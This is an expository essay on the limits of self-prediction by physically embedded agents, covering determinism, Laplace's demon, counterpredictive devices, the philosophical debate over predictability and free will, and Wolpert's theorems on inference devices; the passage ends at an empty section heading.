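# Whether a physically embedded agent can predict its own future actions

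## What it would take for an agent to predict itself

An agent predicts itself when it states, before it acts, what it will do. People do this when they announce what they will order for lunch, and a computer program does it when it prints a true statement about its own later output. Philosophers of free will, logicians and physicists study how far an agent can succeed at this, as do, more recently, researchers who work on artificial agents. Self-prediction is hard mainly because the agent is a physical part of the world it is trying to predict. Its prediction is an event in that world and takes some of the agent's own time and memory to make.

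A small example illustrates most of the difficulties. The noon program is a deterministic program that will print either 0 or 1 at noon. At 11:00 somebody asks it which digit it will print, and it has to answer by 11:30. For some versions of the program, this is trivial. If the code amounts to "print 0 at noon, and answer 0 to anyone who asks", the program always predicts itself correctly. Self-prediction is therefore possible for some programs, and any claim that it is impossible has to specify which programs, questions and resources it covers.

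### Determinism, and where the predictor stands

Under the working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a world is deterministic if, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes what happens afterward. This requires the world to have a well-defined state at each moment and laws that hold everywhere and always. The state and the laws together then logically entail everything that happens later. Fatalism is a different doctrine, which holds that some event will happen whatever anyone does. The noon program's digit, by contrast, depends on the steps the program takes to produce it, and a different instruction at 11:45 might have produced the other digit.

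It is easy to underestimate how much of the world has to go into "the way things are". The same encyclopedia entry uses starlight as its example: the light from Sirius that catches a stargazer's eye tonight was still outside the solar system a month ago, so the state of the solar system a month ago did not settle what she does now. By the same reasoning, to fix everything that happens in the office at noon one needs the state, at 11:00, of a sphere one light-hour in radius, which takes in the whole orbit of Jupiter. (Engineers build computers so that almost none of this makes a difference, and the program's memory and inputs settle the digit. But that is a fact about good engineering, and determinism alone does not supply it.)

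In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known picture of a deterministic world in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, Laplace 1902). He imagined an intelligence, later named Laplace's demon, that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every being at one instant, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as present to it as the past. Laplace wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence, but he took astronomy as evidence that people have a little of its power. He cited in particular the comet whose return Edmond Halley had announced for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun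 near the beginning of April 1759.

Unlike the noon program, Clairaut was predicting something that his calculation did not appreciably affect. Laplace's demon has no effect at all on what it predicts, if we imagine it outside the universe. We can therefore distinguish two kinds of predictability. External predictability is the possibility of working out every future event from outside the universe, given its full state and laws. A deterministic universe is predictable in this sense, but determinism does not guarantee embedded predictability, which is the possibility that some part of the universe predicts every future event in that universe.

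To see why, let A be the digit that the program prints at noon and P the digit that it prints at 11:30 as its prediction. In a deterministic world, the laws and the state at 11:00 already fix both. An outside predictor can set its own answer, P*, equal to A whatever A is, because P* is not an event in the universe. The program has no separate answer to adjust, since its prediction is P itself. That prediction is correct if P = A, but determinism doesn't guarantee that the two digits are equal or that they differ.

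The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism reaches a stronger conclusion, that for finite agents inside the world, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". Parts of an indeterministic world could be highly predictable, and a deterministic world can be unpredictable to every predictor in it. This seems right in the sense that neither property guarantees the other, though determinism does ensure that at 11:00 there is already a fact to find about what the noon digit will be.

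An *embedded agent* is a physical part of the world it acts in and reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of such agents, introduces the idea with two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and buttons. He can hold the entire game in his head and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy, an embedded agent like the noon program, is "playing real life". She is smaller than her environment and made of the same sort of pieces, and her choice of action is "just another fact about the environment". Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, is like Alexei. It considers every computable environment, but it is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments contains it.

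### Programs, simulation and running time

Proving anything about what a program can work out requires an exact definition of a program. Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) describes a machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol or none. The machine reads one square at a time. A finite table lists, for each combination of internal state and scanned symbol, what to write, whether to move along the tape, and which state to enter next. Nothing else influences the machine, so it is deterministic. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that such machines can compute everything that is computable at all. The noon program is in effect a Turing machine with a limited tape and a deadline.

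Simulating a machine means working out what it does by going through its steps on another machine. Turing showed that a single *universal machine* can do this for any Turing machine. The universal machine's tape holds the target machine's table of instructions, written as a string of letters, and a record of the target's current configuration: the symbols on its tape, the square it is reading and its internal state. The universal machine looks up the line of the table that applies, carries it out on the record, writes down the new record and begins again. Each step of the target takes the universal machine many steps, because it has to search the table, compare strings of symbols and copy out a whole record.

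A time bound is a limit on the number of steps a computation may take, usually as a function of the length of the input, such as n² steps for an input of n symbols. Turing's notion of computability has no such limit. A function counts as computable if some machine gets to the answer "regardless of the amount of time it takes", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* puts it. The noon program, however, must answer by a deadline. If its computer performs a billion steps a second, it can take 1.8 trillion steps between the question and the deadline, and 3.6 trillion between the question and noon.

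The halting problem is to decide, for every Turing machine and every input, whether the machine will ever stop. Turing himself treated some related problems, including whether a given machine ever prints a 0. No Turing machine can solve either problem for all machines. The printing problem resembles the question in the office, but it sets no limit on the number of steps. A simulator can always find out whether a machine prints a 0 within its first 3.6 trillion steps by running it for that many steps. So the halting problem does not by itself make the noon digit unpredictable, though it leaves open who can compute the digit by 11:30.

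Results like Turing's rest on a diagonal argument. If somebody claims to have a general method for answering some question about every machine, we can build a machine that runs the method on itself, waits for the answer and then does the reverse. The method gives a false answer or none about this machine, so it is not general. The name goes back to Georg Cantor, who showed that no list contains every infinite sequence of digits. Taking the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second and so on down the diagonal, and changing each one, produces a sequence that differs from every sequence on the list. The same construction shows that no program predicts all programs.

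Turing worried that the shorter argument might leave readers with the feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he based his own proof on a machine that involves no reversal or defiance. At a certain point, the machine is in effect told to calculate the first n figures that it prints itself and write down the nth. It never finds that figure, because it needs its own output in order to produce that output.

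### Four ways for the noon program to fail

One obstacle is that the prediction can change the outcome. Suppose that a program keeps a log file, and that at noon it prints 1 if the file has an odd number of lines and 0 if the number is even. At 11:00 the file has 41 lines, and the program is asked what it will print. If it counts the lines and answers 1, it will be wrong, because its answer is logged as line 42. It can correct for this by counting the extra line in advance and answering 0. Let f(p) be the digit the program prints at noon if it answers p. A correct answer is a *fixed point*, a p for which f(p) = p. With two digits, there are only four possible functions f. Two of them give the same digit whatever the answer was, as in the log file example, and each has exactly one fixed point. A third copies the answer, so both 0 and 1 would be correct. The fourth reverses the answer, as a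 counterpredictive device does, so no answer is correct, however much memory, speed or data the program has.

A more ordinary obstacle is lack of memory. To simulate itself in full, the program needs a record of its own state, stored in the same memory as everything else. If the memory has N bits, it can be in 2^N states, but a record that uses only m of those bits, with m smaller than N, has only 2^m possible patterns, so some different states must share a record. *Embedded Agency* makes the corresponding point about Emmy, who cannot store an accurate, detailed model of her whole environment because she is smaller than it. This counting argument does not by itself rule out self-prediction, because the program only has to get one digit right, and states that share a record may all lead to the same digit. Some states also have very short descriptions, such as "all zeros".

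Even with enough memory, the program may not have time to compute its output in advance. Suppose the noon digit is the result of a background calculation that runs from 11:00 to noon, and nobody knows a shortcut. The program can simulate this calculation on a second processor of the same speed, but each simulated step takes ten real ones. By 11:30 the simulation has covered 180 billion steps, which is only the first three minutes of the calculation. A machine a hundred times faster, with the same tenfold overhead, would have the digit by 11:06. The digit can therefore be calculated before noon, but not by this program at its current speed.

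The remaining obstacle is inexact data, which for a digital program come mostly from outside, since it can read its own memory exactly. Suppose a program must print 1 if the room is warmer than 20 °C at noon and 0 otherwise. At 11:00 its sensor reads 19.9 ± 0.2 °C. Even if the program could show that the temperature will not change before noon, it could not tell which digit it will print. Laplace held that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and that the only difference is our ignorance. That is true in his deterministic world, but determinism does not remove the sensor's error. In chaotic systems, such errors also grow by a factor of about 2.7 every Lyapunov time.

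### What counts as success

Whether the noon program can predict itself also depends on whether it must predict one action or all of them. Embedded predictability requires a single predictor that gets every future event right, so one miss by each candidate is enough to refute it. Even then, a program could predict its noon digit correctly every day for a year. The claim that every predictor misses some event is also weaker than the claim that there is one event they all miss. For example, the noon program misses the digit, but the colleague with the fast machine predicts it correctly.

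An agent also doesn't always need certainty. Laplace introduced his all-knowing intelligence at the start of a book about probability, a theory for those who don't know everything. He described three urns, A, B and C, one containing only black balls and the other two only white. For someone who knows only this, the probability of drawing a black ball from C is one third. It rises to one half if they learn that A is white, and to certainty if they learn that B is white as well. The probability changes only because their information does. In the same way, the program with the thermometer can report a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, of 0.4 that it will print a 1. The digit printed on a single noon can't show that this credence is wrong, but the digits printed over many noons could. So a proof that no program always gives the correct digit doesn't settle how good a program's probabilities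 can be.

A *revealed* prediction is one that reaches the predicted system before it acts. If the colleague seals his answer in an envelope until the afternoon, even a program built to defy forecasts can't use that answer to do the opposite. A system's prediction about itself is not always revealed either, because the part that acts may have no access to it. This happens if the routine that answers questions writes its result to a part of memory that the printing routine never reads.

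Finally, the program may decide its output instead of forecasting it. At 11:00 it puts a 0 into a memory cell, gives 0 as its answer, and at noon prints whatever the cell contains. Its answer is reliably correct because it has already decided what to print, whereas the colleague had to find something out about the program to give the same answer. Deciding avoids many of the obstacles, since it takes one bit of memory, hardly any time and no thermometer. But it works only if the program still controls the digit, and fails if another routine overwrites the cell at 11:50. Predicting an action can also make it harder to decide on one. An agent that chooses by comparing its options has to consider what would happen if it took each of them, and *Embedded Agency* points out that this becomes hard to make sense of once the agent already knows which one it will take.

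## The device that does the opposite of what is predicted

Of the four ways in which a yes-or-no action can depend on an announced prediction, reversal is the only one that leaves no correct prediction to make. It is also very easy to build. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, uses a box with a red lamp and a green lamp. If somebody feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if the prediction is red, it flashes green. The whole program fits in three lines:

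```
read prediction
if prediction is "green", light the red lamp
otherwise, light the green lamp
```

Every step in the device's operation is deterministic. Ismael points out that any physical system that computes a two-valued function can serve as a counterpredictive device, so a deterministic universe can contain such devices just as it can contain light switches.

The philosopher Richard Holton imagined a superintelligent predictor faced with a box of this kind. Takács retells the story with clock times in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. The predictor has to predict which of two bulbs will light at noon, and it records its prediction by pressing a coloured button at 11:59. It knows every law of physics and exactly how the box works, and it can use as much computing power as it likes. It is even warned that the box exists only to make its prediction fail. The prediction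 still fails, because pressing the button for one bulb lights the other.

This is the *paradox of predictability*. In a deterministic world, the laws and the state of things at 11:00 already settle which lamp will light at noon, so a predictor that knows all of this should be able to work out the colour. Yet whichever colour it announces is wrong. (People can behave like the box. Takács imagines a diner whose friend predicts that she will order the paella, and who orders something else to prove him wrong.)

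### Three equations for two unknowns

In 2010, the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers reduced the puzzle to a few equations. One part of the universe prints a prediction P at time t1, and another part performs an action A at a later time t2. Both P and A are either 0 or 1, and the predictor succeeds if P = A. Rummens and Cuypers add two conditions. Under the revelation condition, P reaches the predicted system before it acts. Under the counterpredictive condition, the system does the opposite of any prediction that reaches it, so A = not-P. The predictor could then succeed only if P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. They also grant the predictor unlimited information and computing power, so a lack of either can't explain the failure.

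We can also see from the equations how this can happen in a deterministic world. Let U₀ be the complete state of the universe at the start. The laws then fix both digits as functions of that state, P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀). An outside predictor has to satisfy P* = A, where P* is its own answer. This adds a third equation but also a third unknown, so the system always has a solution. The predictor inside the universe has to satisfy P = A, which adds a third equation but no new unknown, and the first two equations have already fixed both P and A. Mathematicians call such a system overdetermined. It has a solution only if g and h give the same digit, and the box is wired so that they give different ones.

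Suppose that the predictor finds no consistent answer by 11:59 and presses green, because its programmer made green the default. Then P = 0 and A = 1, and the outsider's answer is P* = 1. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so it may know as it presses green that the red lamp will light. But it can't press red to say so, because then the green lamp would light instead. The box prevents the predictor from announcing the correct answer, but the predictor may still hold that answer in a part of its memory that isn't connected to the button.

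Nobody can build a cleverer box that defies the outsider as well. Such a box would need A = not-P*, and since P* = A, this means A = not-A, an action that both happens and doesn't. No event in the universe corresponds to P*, so there is nothing to attach a wire to. The outsider can avoid being defied only if it cannot tell anyone inside the universe what it knows.

Rummens and Cuypers also think that when an action depends on the prediction of it, there will generally be no correct prediction. This seems too strong. With two possible actions, only one of the four possible dependences has no fixed point, meaning no prediction that would come true if it were made. With n possible actions, the share of dependences with no fixed point is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 35% for ten actions and never rises above 37%. A dependence picked at random would therefore usually allow a correct prediction. Real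 dependences aren't picked at random, so these figures don't estimate how often real forecasters fail, but overdetermination alone is not a reason to expect failure. In many cases the dependence is also too small to matter. In Rummens and Cuypers's own example, an astronomer who calculates where Jupiter will be can ignore the gravitational pull of the calculation.

They also claim to have found a single event that no part of the universe can predict, however powerful it is, but this is true only of the part that has to press the button. A colleague who sees it press green can correctly predict red by writing "red" on a slip of paper and putting it in an envelope. We could wire a second device to the colleague's slip, but a third person could then predict what that device does. So the argument shows that every predictor that has to reveal its answers fails on some event, but the event is different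 for each predictor. This is enough to refute embedded predictability for such predictors, but the argument doesn't cover predictors that never reveal their answers.

### The debate of the 1960s

Decades earlier, in 1950, the philosopher Karl Popper had claimed that even in classical physics a machine cannot fully predict itself. The British brain scientist Donald MacKay then considered what would happen if a person read a description of her own brain. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), a talk to a Christian audience, he argued that believers had nothing to fear from a complete mechanical explanation of the brain. He imagined a super-scientist who can see everything in your brain, calculates what you are about to decide, and writes it down.

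MacKay asked what would happen if you read and believed a scientist's description of your brain. If it describes the part that deals with metabolism, little changes. If it describes the part that controls your breathing, the excitement of reading may change your breathing slightly, but the scientist can allow for this and write a description that becomes accurate when you read it. If it describes the part that takes in what you read, whatever the scientist writes will change that part, so believing the description would make it out of date. MacKay called such a description "logically indeterminate" for you, though it is valid for the scientist as long as he keeps it to himself.

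A description of your brain as it was before you read the paper is out of date once you have read it, but the scientist could try to describe your brain as it will be afterwards, as he did with the breathing. MacKay said that this is impossible, because your brain would already have to be in the state that the description is supposed to produce. But your brain would only have to be in that state once you had finished reading. Leaving aside whether a full description would fit in your head, whether an accurate description exists depends on how you would react to reading each candidate. There is none if you react as the box does, but MacKay hadn't shown that every brain reacts that way.

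MacKay also concluded that the scientist's description isn't really true, because he took truth to be something anyone would be right to believe. This is an odd standard. If a sealed envelope contains the word "red" and the red lamp lights at noon, most people would say the prediction was true, even though feeding it to the box would have made it false.

In 1965, Michael Scriven considered a predictor that keeps its answer secret. The person being predicted has the same information and ability to calculate as the predictor, so she can work out what it will conclude and do the opposite. Her action still depends on the prediction, because both come from the same earlier facts. Scriven inferred that the information must imply either a false prediction or none, and he called this an essential unpredictability in human behaviour.

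That inference is mistaken because information can imply something that somebody can't derive from it. In a deterministic world, a complete set of facts and laws implies the person's action, whatever she intends. Scriven's story, if it works, shows only that a particular predictor in that world can't correctly derive her action from those facts and laws.

David Lewis and J. S. Richardson (1966) doubted that the story works, because Scriven had assumed that both the predictor and the person could finish calculating. The time each needs depends on how much calculating the other does. Suppose each needs one minute for its own affairs, plus enough time to retrace everything the other does. If the predictor takes p minutes and the person takes a minutes, then p = 1 + a and a = 1 + p, so p = p + 2, and no amount of time is enough for both. If one of them is faster or has more time, that one may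 finish and win.

This objection doesn't apply to the box with buttons. The prediction is due at 11:59, and in the following minute the box only has to switch on the lamp of the other colour. A fast predictor might try to wait until the box no longer has time to react, but we can make the box's switch faster, and an announcement made a microsecond before the lamp lights hardly counts as a prediction.

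Victor Gijsbers has more recently taken Scriven's side. By Takács's account, he argues that neither the announcement nor the predictor's place in the universe is essential. If an outside predictor uses a procedure that a device inside the universe can also carry out, the device can run the procedure and do the opposite. Gijsbers takes this to be Turing's proof about the halting problem in another form. Being outside indeed doesn't help a predictor whose general method can be copied. But the lamp, like the noon program, has a deadline, so an outside predictor can simulate everything up to noon. To defy the prediction, a device has to finish the same simulation before noon while being part of what it simulates, which raises Lewis and Richardson's question about time again.

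In 1968, Alvin Goldman asked whether a person could read a complete and correct account of her own life, past and future, without making it false. He thought that some deterministic universes contain such a *book of life* and a reader who does what it describes. Whoever wrote the book would have to account for the effect of every line on its reader and find a fixed point, a text that comes true when she reads it. Rummens and Cuypers concede that this is possible but call it a quirky exception with no philosophical significance. A complete book would be extremely unusual, but people often read single predictions of this kind. A diary entry that reads "dentist, 3 p.m." is a prediction about the person who reads it, and it often comes true partly because she reads it.

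P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans (1970) replied to MacKay by writing the action as a function of the prediction and looking for a prediction that equals the action it produces. They also noted that a computer can contradict a prediction just as a person can, if its program outputs 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, calls their analysis the clearest and most accurate to date and complains that it has had too little attention.

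Most of these authors hoped to learn something about free will. The box makes this look unpromising, because nobody thinks that a lamp with crossed wires is free. Predictability doesn't seem to rule out freedom, either. If a neighbour predicts that you will help him mend his shed, and you do so because you have no reason to refuse, his correct prediction doesn't make you less free. Fink similarly concludes in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* that "unpredictable" is a very poor reconstruction of "free".

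### Ismael's answer

Ismael starts from the expectation behind the puzzle, that some part of a deterministic universe could in principle know enough to predict everything. She calls such a part a natural oracle. If a natural oracle could exist, we could connect it to a counterpredictive device, which would be like sending information from the future into the past. She compares this with a rocket, imagined by the philosopher John Earman, that can fire a probe into its own past. The rocket fires unless a safety switch is on, and the switch goes on only if a sensor detects the returning probe, so the rocket fires if and only if it doesn't. The only consistent histories are those in which something goes wrong, such as the sensor jamming. It would be strange if ordinary deterministic physics needed initial conditions that guaranteed such accidents whenever somebody connected a good enough predictor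 to a counterpredictive device.

Part of Ismael's answer is that no natural oracle could get the information it needs. In Newton's physics, a list of past events fixes what happens next only if the list is complete, because the pull of a missing body could change the outcome. No part of the universe can observe that the list is complete. In special relativity, only events near enough for light to arrive in time matter, but as with the light from Sirius, some of them are still out of everyone's sight. A burst of radiation 10 million kilometres from the office at 11:59 will arrive 33 seconds later, and nothing in the office can register it before then. Ismael denies that the office is merely late in learning of the burst. Relativity gives no objective time order to events too far apart for light to connect them, so she thinks there is no sense in which the burst has already happened for somebody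 in the office at 11:59.

A prediction can also interfere with what it predicts. If every route from the earlier facts to the lamp passes through the prediction, the predictor has to work out what it will predict before it can work out the colour. Its answer then becomes a new fact that changes the colour, so it has to start again. A separate forecast that is kept hidden avoids the problem because it isn't on the route. Ismael thinks this interference is negligible when people predict the tides in New Zealand or the winner of an Oscar, but large when they predict how others will behave. Election forecasts affect who turns out to vote, and stock traders act on one another's predictions.

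Missing information explains why determinism doesn't guarantee a natural oracle. But it doesn't explain why the predictor fails in the office, where a burst of radiation is very unlikely and the box reverses the button whatever is happening millions of kilometres away. Rummens and Cuypers's predictor has all the information and still fails, while a predictor that lacks nearly all the information about the universe will do very well with an ordinary lamp on a timer. The predictor in the office therefore fails because of interference. Syrakos criticises Ismael for attributing the paradox to predictors' ignorance of the initial state, but this objection applies only to the part of her answer about missing information.

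### "Will your answer be no?"

The same kind of interference occurs without a box. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael imagines a computer that stores every known fact and displays answers on a screen. We ask it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Displaying "no" would make "yes" the correct answer, and displaying "yes" would make "no" the correct answer, so it is wrong either way. If it leaves the screen blank, the correct answer is "no", but the computer hasn't given it.

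Ismael argues against forbidding the question as a trick of language, because it is about an ordinary physical fact, namely which word appears on a screen. Another computer, or this one at another time, could answer it correctly. We also can't isolate this fact from the others the computer has to predict. A camera may record the word, somebody may read it and tell a friend, and the current in the circuits depends on it. If the computer can't predict what it will display, it can't predict these facts either.

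Now we ask the device, "What will your answer be?" Whatever it displays will be correct, whether "yes", "no" or "paella". Its stored facts don't help it choose what to display, because they don't make any answer more correct than another. In Ismael's view, an agent's decisions are like these answers, since you can't be wrong about what you will decide if your deciding is what settles it.

Both questions concern the same event, a word on a screen, and the same computer gives the answer. The only difference is in how the correctness of the answer depends on the answer itself. With the first question the dependence is a reversal, and with the second it is a copy. So a general claim that a system can't predict its own output is false, as is a general claim that it can. (The box and the screen both require a definite answer. A prediction stated as a probability can sometimes stay correct after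 being revealed.)

### Is the game simply rigged?

Syrakos, an engineer at the University of Cyprus, thinks philosophers have made far too much of the puzzle. In his view, it shows only that one can't predict something while acting in a way that falsifies the prediction, and it has no bearing on determinism or predictability. His main example is a small universe of five dominoes in a row, with a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. If the block is in the slot nearer to the dominoes, it props up the last one, which stays standing. If it is in the farther slot, the last domino falls. You have to predict what will happen by placing the block in the near slot for "it will fall" or in the far slot for "it will stand".

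Syrakos restates this apparent test of foresight without the word "predict": place the block so that either it is in the near slot and the last domino falls, or it is in the far slot and the last domino stands. The laws of the domino universe rule out both combinations, so it is no surprise that the task can't be done, and knowing more about dominoes would not help.

Another of his examples rules out a correct prediction without reversing anything. You hold a pencil one metre above the floor while a timer runs, and you have to predict what the timer will read when the pencil lands. You indicate your prediction by how long you hold the pencil, so holding it for two seconds means "two". The pencil takes about 0.45 seconds to fall, so if you hold it for P seconds, the timer reads about P + 0.45 when it lands. Every prediction you can make this way is therefore too low.

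Syrakos infers that counterpredictive devices are nothing special. With a suitable rule about what counts as a prediction, a pebble or a door knob could be one. Swapping the labels on Holton's two buttons confirms this. With the same wiring, pressing the button marked "red" then lights the red bulb, and the predictor can't fail. So whether the box is counterpredictive depends on both its wiring and the convention for reading its buttons.

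He is right that the laws fix what happens in all these examples, and that the impossible instruction reveals no gap in them. He is also right that the predictor's task is impossible, not just very hard. But the puzzle still bears on predictability. Embedded predictability covers every future event, and the box is a physically possible case in which a predictor inside the universe can't give the right answer at the required time and in the required form. This is true even if it is obvious once somebody has pointed it out, and for centuries people have read Laplace's demon as if it could be inside the universe and tell us the future.

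The objection about conventions is also weaker than it seems. A predictor has to use some convention if anyone is to learn its prediction, and a builder who knows the convention can wire the box to do the opposite. A person who understands the predictor's language can do the opposite without any rewiring. Ismael adds that we can describe the arrangement without mentioning predictions, as a system that carries information about the past into a device that uses it to bring about the opposite result.

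### When the predictor is also the device

So far, the predictor and the box have been separate. Syrakos also considers a computer that predicts its own future and then acts against its prediction. It is in a sealed room with the dominoes, has a mechanical arm for moving the block, and simulates everything in the room, including itself. The simulation works until the arm has to move. The arm's movement depends on the computer's prediction about the last domino, which it hasn't made yet, so the simulation can't continue. If the computer assumes that the domino will fall and continues from there, the simulated arm puts the block in the near slot and the domino stands. If it assumes instead that the domino will stand, the domino falls. Repeating the calculation only makes the answer alternate.

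An agent is its own counterpredictive device if the part of it that acts has access to its prediction and responds by doing the opposite. Removing either the access or the contrary response removes this obstacle to self-prediction.

Takács thinks the obstacle is much more general and that no physical agent can predict itself, even with complete information. In her example, Peter has a computer that is given the state of his brain and the relevant laws. It calculates what he will decide later in the day, and he reads the result on a monitor. Reading it changes his brain, so the facts used in the calculation no longer describe him completely. The new facts may lead to a different decision, so the computer has to calculate again, and reading the new result changes his brain again. She argues that Peter can never predict his own decisions, because he can always contradict what he reads.

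But his brain can change without his decision changing. Suppose Peter reads on the monitor that he will have tea at four. He now has a new belief, but he still likes tea. A calculation that included the effect of reading "tea" would still predict tea, so the prediction was correct. Takács's argument shows that Peter's computer has to account for the effect of its own message, as the noon program did when it counted the extra line in its log file. To show that no message can be right, she must also assume that Peter will contradict whatever he reads. He may well be able to do so, but whether he will depends on what he wants.

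The paradox of predictability does not stop an agent from predicting its own actions if it has no wish to defy its predictions. If a diner dislikes fish and will order the paella whatever she has predicted, "paella" is the only correct prediction. If she likes both dishes and orders whichever she predicts, either prediction would be correct, and she can make one true by choosing it. She still needs either enough time, memory and information to find a correct prediction, or a decision that settles what she will order.

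Few people always defy predictions or always comply with them. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people reject predictions revealed to them under certain conditions, such as when they discover that the predictor is trying to manipulate them. A person might order the lunch a friend predicted, but order something else if an advertiser had made the same prediction. The mechanism that produces these different reactions can be fully deterministic. Rummens and Cuypers call this ability to accept or reject predictions take-it-or-leave-it control.

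An agent can also reverse its own predictions without wanting to. Suppose a man on a diet is deciding whether to eat a slice of cake. If he predicts that he will resist, he relaxes and eats it. If he predicts that he will give in, he is alarmed and leaves the table without eating it. He would like an accurate forecast, but either prediction would lead him to do the opposite. A friend who knows that he always starts out confident that he will resist can correctly predict that he will eat the cake, as long as she doesn't tell him.

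## The computer that must answer any question about its universe

Holton's box and the man on a diet defeat predictions by reacting to them. A predictor can also fail when nothing reacts to its predictions, if other people choose the questions. Ismael's computer fails this way when somebody asks whether its answer will be "no". In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert built a general theory around such questions. He looked for limits that hold under any laws of physics, for any physical system that predicts, observes, remembers or controls things. Unlike the argument about the box, his results also cover predictors whose answers stay secret.

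### Histories, set-ups and answers

Wolpert starts with a set U of possible histories of the universe. Each is a complete history, past and future, consistent with the laws of physics. Any physical quantity is then a function on U. For instance, the temperature in the office at noon is a function that takes a history and returns a number. A predictor inside the universe is also a physical system, so the question somebody asks it and its answer are functions on U too.

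Wolpert's model of a predictor consists of only these two functions. The set-up function X gives the device's prepared state, including the question and any data and programs loaded into it. The answer function Y gives the device's answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. An *inference device* is any such pair (X, Y) for which each answer occurs in at least one history.

The device has to predict a variable Γ, which has at least two possible values. The device *infers* Γ if, for every value γ, there is a set-up x that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?". In symbols, every history u with X(u) = x must have Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise.

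Here is a universe with only four possible histories, in which a device infers whether the sky will be cloudy at noon:

| History u | Set-up X(u) | Answer Y(u) | Sky at noon Γ(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | "Will it be cloudy?" | 1 | cloudy |
| b | "Will it be cloudy?" | −1 | clear |
| c | "Will it be clear?" | 1 | clear |
| d | "Will it be clear?" | −1 | cloudy |

In histories a and b, somebody asks whether it will be cloudy, and in c and d, they ask whether it will be clear. The device answers correctly in all four. Now suppose the laws also allow a fifth history, in which somebody asks whether it will be cloudy, the device answers −1, and the sky is cloudy. The device then no longer infers the weather, however unlikely that history is, because inference requires that the laws rule out a wrong answer.

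In other respects the definition is lenient. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, points out that a device counts as successful even if its user was asking about something else and it answered our question correctly by accident. This leniency strengthens the impossibility results, since devices fail even by this standard, but weakens the possibility results. For example, Wolpert proves that any variable with three or more values can be inferred by some device. His construction gives every history its own set-up, so preparing the device would mean fixing the entire history of the universe.

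### The first demon theorem

Wolpert's first result is that for every device there is a variable it doesn't infer. One such variable is the device's own answer, so that Γ = Y. To infer it, the device would need one set-up that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer 1?" and another that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer −1?". Any set-up works for the first question, because both possible answers are correct. To answer the second correctly, the device would have to answer 1 if its answer is −1, and −1 if its answer is 1. Every history with the required set-up would therefore have Y(u) = −Y(u), which neither 1 nor −1 satisfies. Since every set-up occurs in at least one history, no set-up meets the requirement.

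We can check this in the table. In histories a and c, the device answers 1, so the correct answer to "Is your answer −1?" is −1. In b and d, it answers −1, so the correct answer is 1. The device therefore answers this question incorrectly in all four histories, although it is never wrong about the weather.

The question can also be put as an ordinary question about the future. Suppose the device answers at 11:30, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, in a deterministic universe where different states never merge into one. Let H be the set of states the universe can be in at noon if the device answered 1. If the device is asked whether the universe will be outside H at noon, the correct answer is yes exactly when the device has answered −1, so it always gets this wrong.

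Wolpert concludes that Laplace was mistaken "in a limited sense", because even a universe that ran like a giant clock could not contain an intellect that reliably predicts the universe's future. The result limits embedded predictability but not external predictability, since an outside predictor's answer is not part of any history in U.

The theorem allows Laplace to build a second demon that can answer the question the first gets wrong. He could even assemble a large team of demons, with an overseer that picks the right one for each question. But the team and its overseer together form another device with a single answer function, so they too get a question about their own answer wrong.

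### A predictor faced with its copy

An earlier argument, in Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I* (2000), uses two computers instead of one. The paper supposes that a computer can predict any physical system, and has it predict a copy of itself. The original must say whether the copy's answer will be 1, and the copy must say whether the original's answer will be −1, both by the same deadline.

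If the two answers are the same, the original is right and the copy is wrong. If they differ, the copy is right and the original is wrong. So one of them always fails, even if they have no contact after they are set up. Wolpert used a copy to avoid assuming that a computer can refer to itself. He had to assume instead that the universe has room for two such computers, and that the set-up of one doesn't restrict the set-up of the other.

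A computer and its copy cannot each take every yes-or-no question about the other's output if that output states both the question and the answer. Suppose the copy can take n different questions. It then has at least n different outputs, and there are at least 2ⁿ yes-or-no questions about which of them it will give. To take all of those, the original must be able to take more questions than the copy. By the same reasoning, the copy must be able to take more than the original, and both cannot be true. Wolpert avoids this problem by asking only about the answers.

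The *second demon theorem* extends the story of the copy to any two devices. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every set-up of one can occur together with every set-up of the other, and proves that two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other. He illustrates this with a grid of particles, but a simpler grid shows why it is true. Each row is a set-up of the first device, and each column is a set-up of the second. A square is "same" if the two devices always give the same answer under those set-ups, and "opposite" if they always give different answers.

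The first device can infer the second device's answer only if one row is all "same", for the question "Is its answer 1?", and another is all "opposite", for "Is its answer −1?". The second can infer the first's answer only if one column is all "same" and another is all "opposite". These conditions can't both hold, because the square where the "same" row meets the "opposite" column would have to be both "same" and "opposite".

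Inference in one direction is still possible. If the top row is all "same" and the bottom row all "opposite", the first device infers the second. Wolpert also shows that three devices can form a ring in which each infers the next, provided that any two can be set up freely but not all three at once. If all the devices in a universe are distinguishable, at most one can infer all the others, a kind of result he jokingly calls a "monotheism theorem".

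### Why a better computer doesn't help

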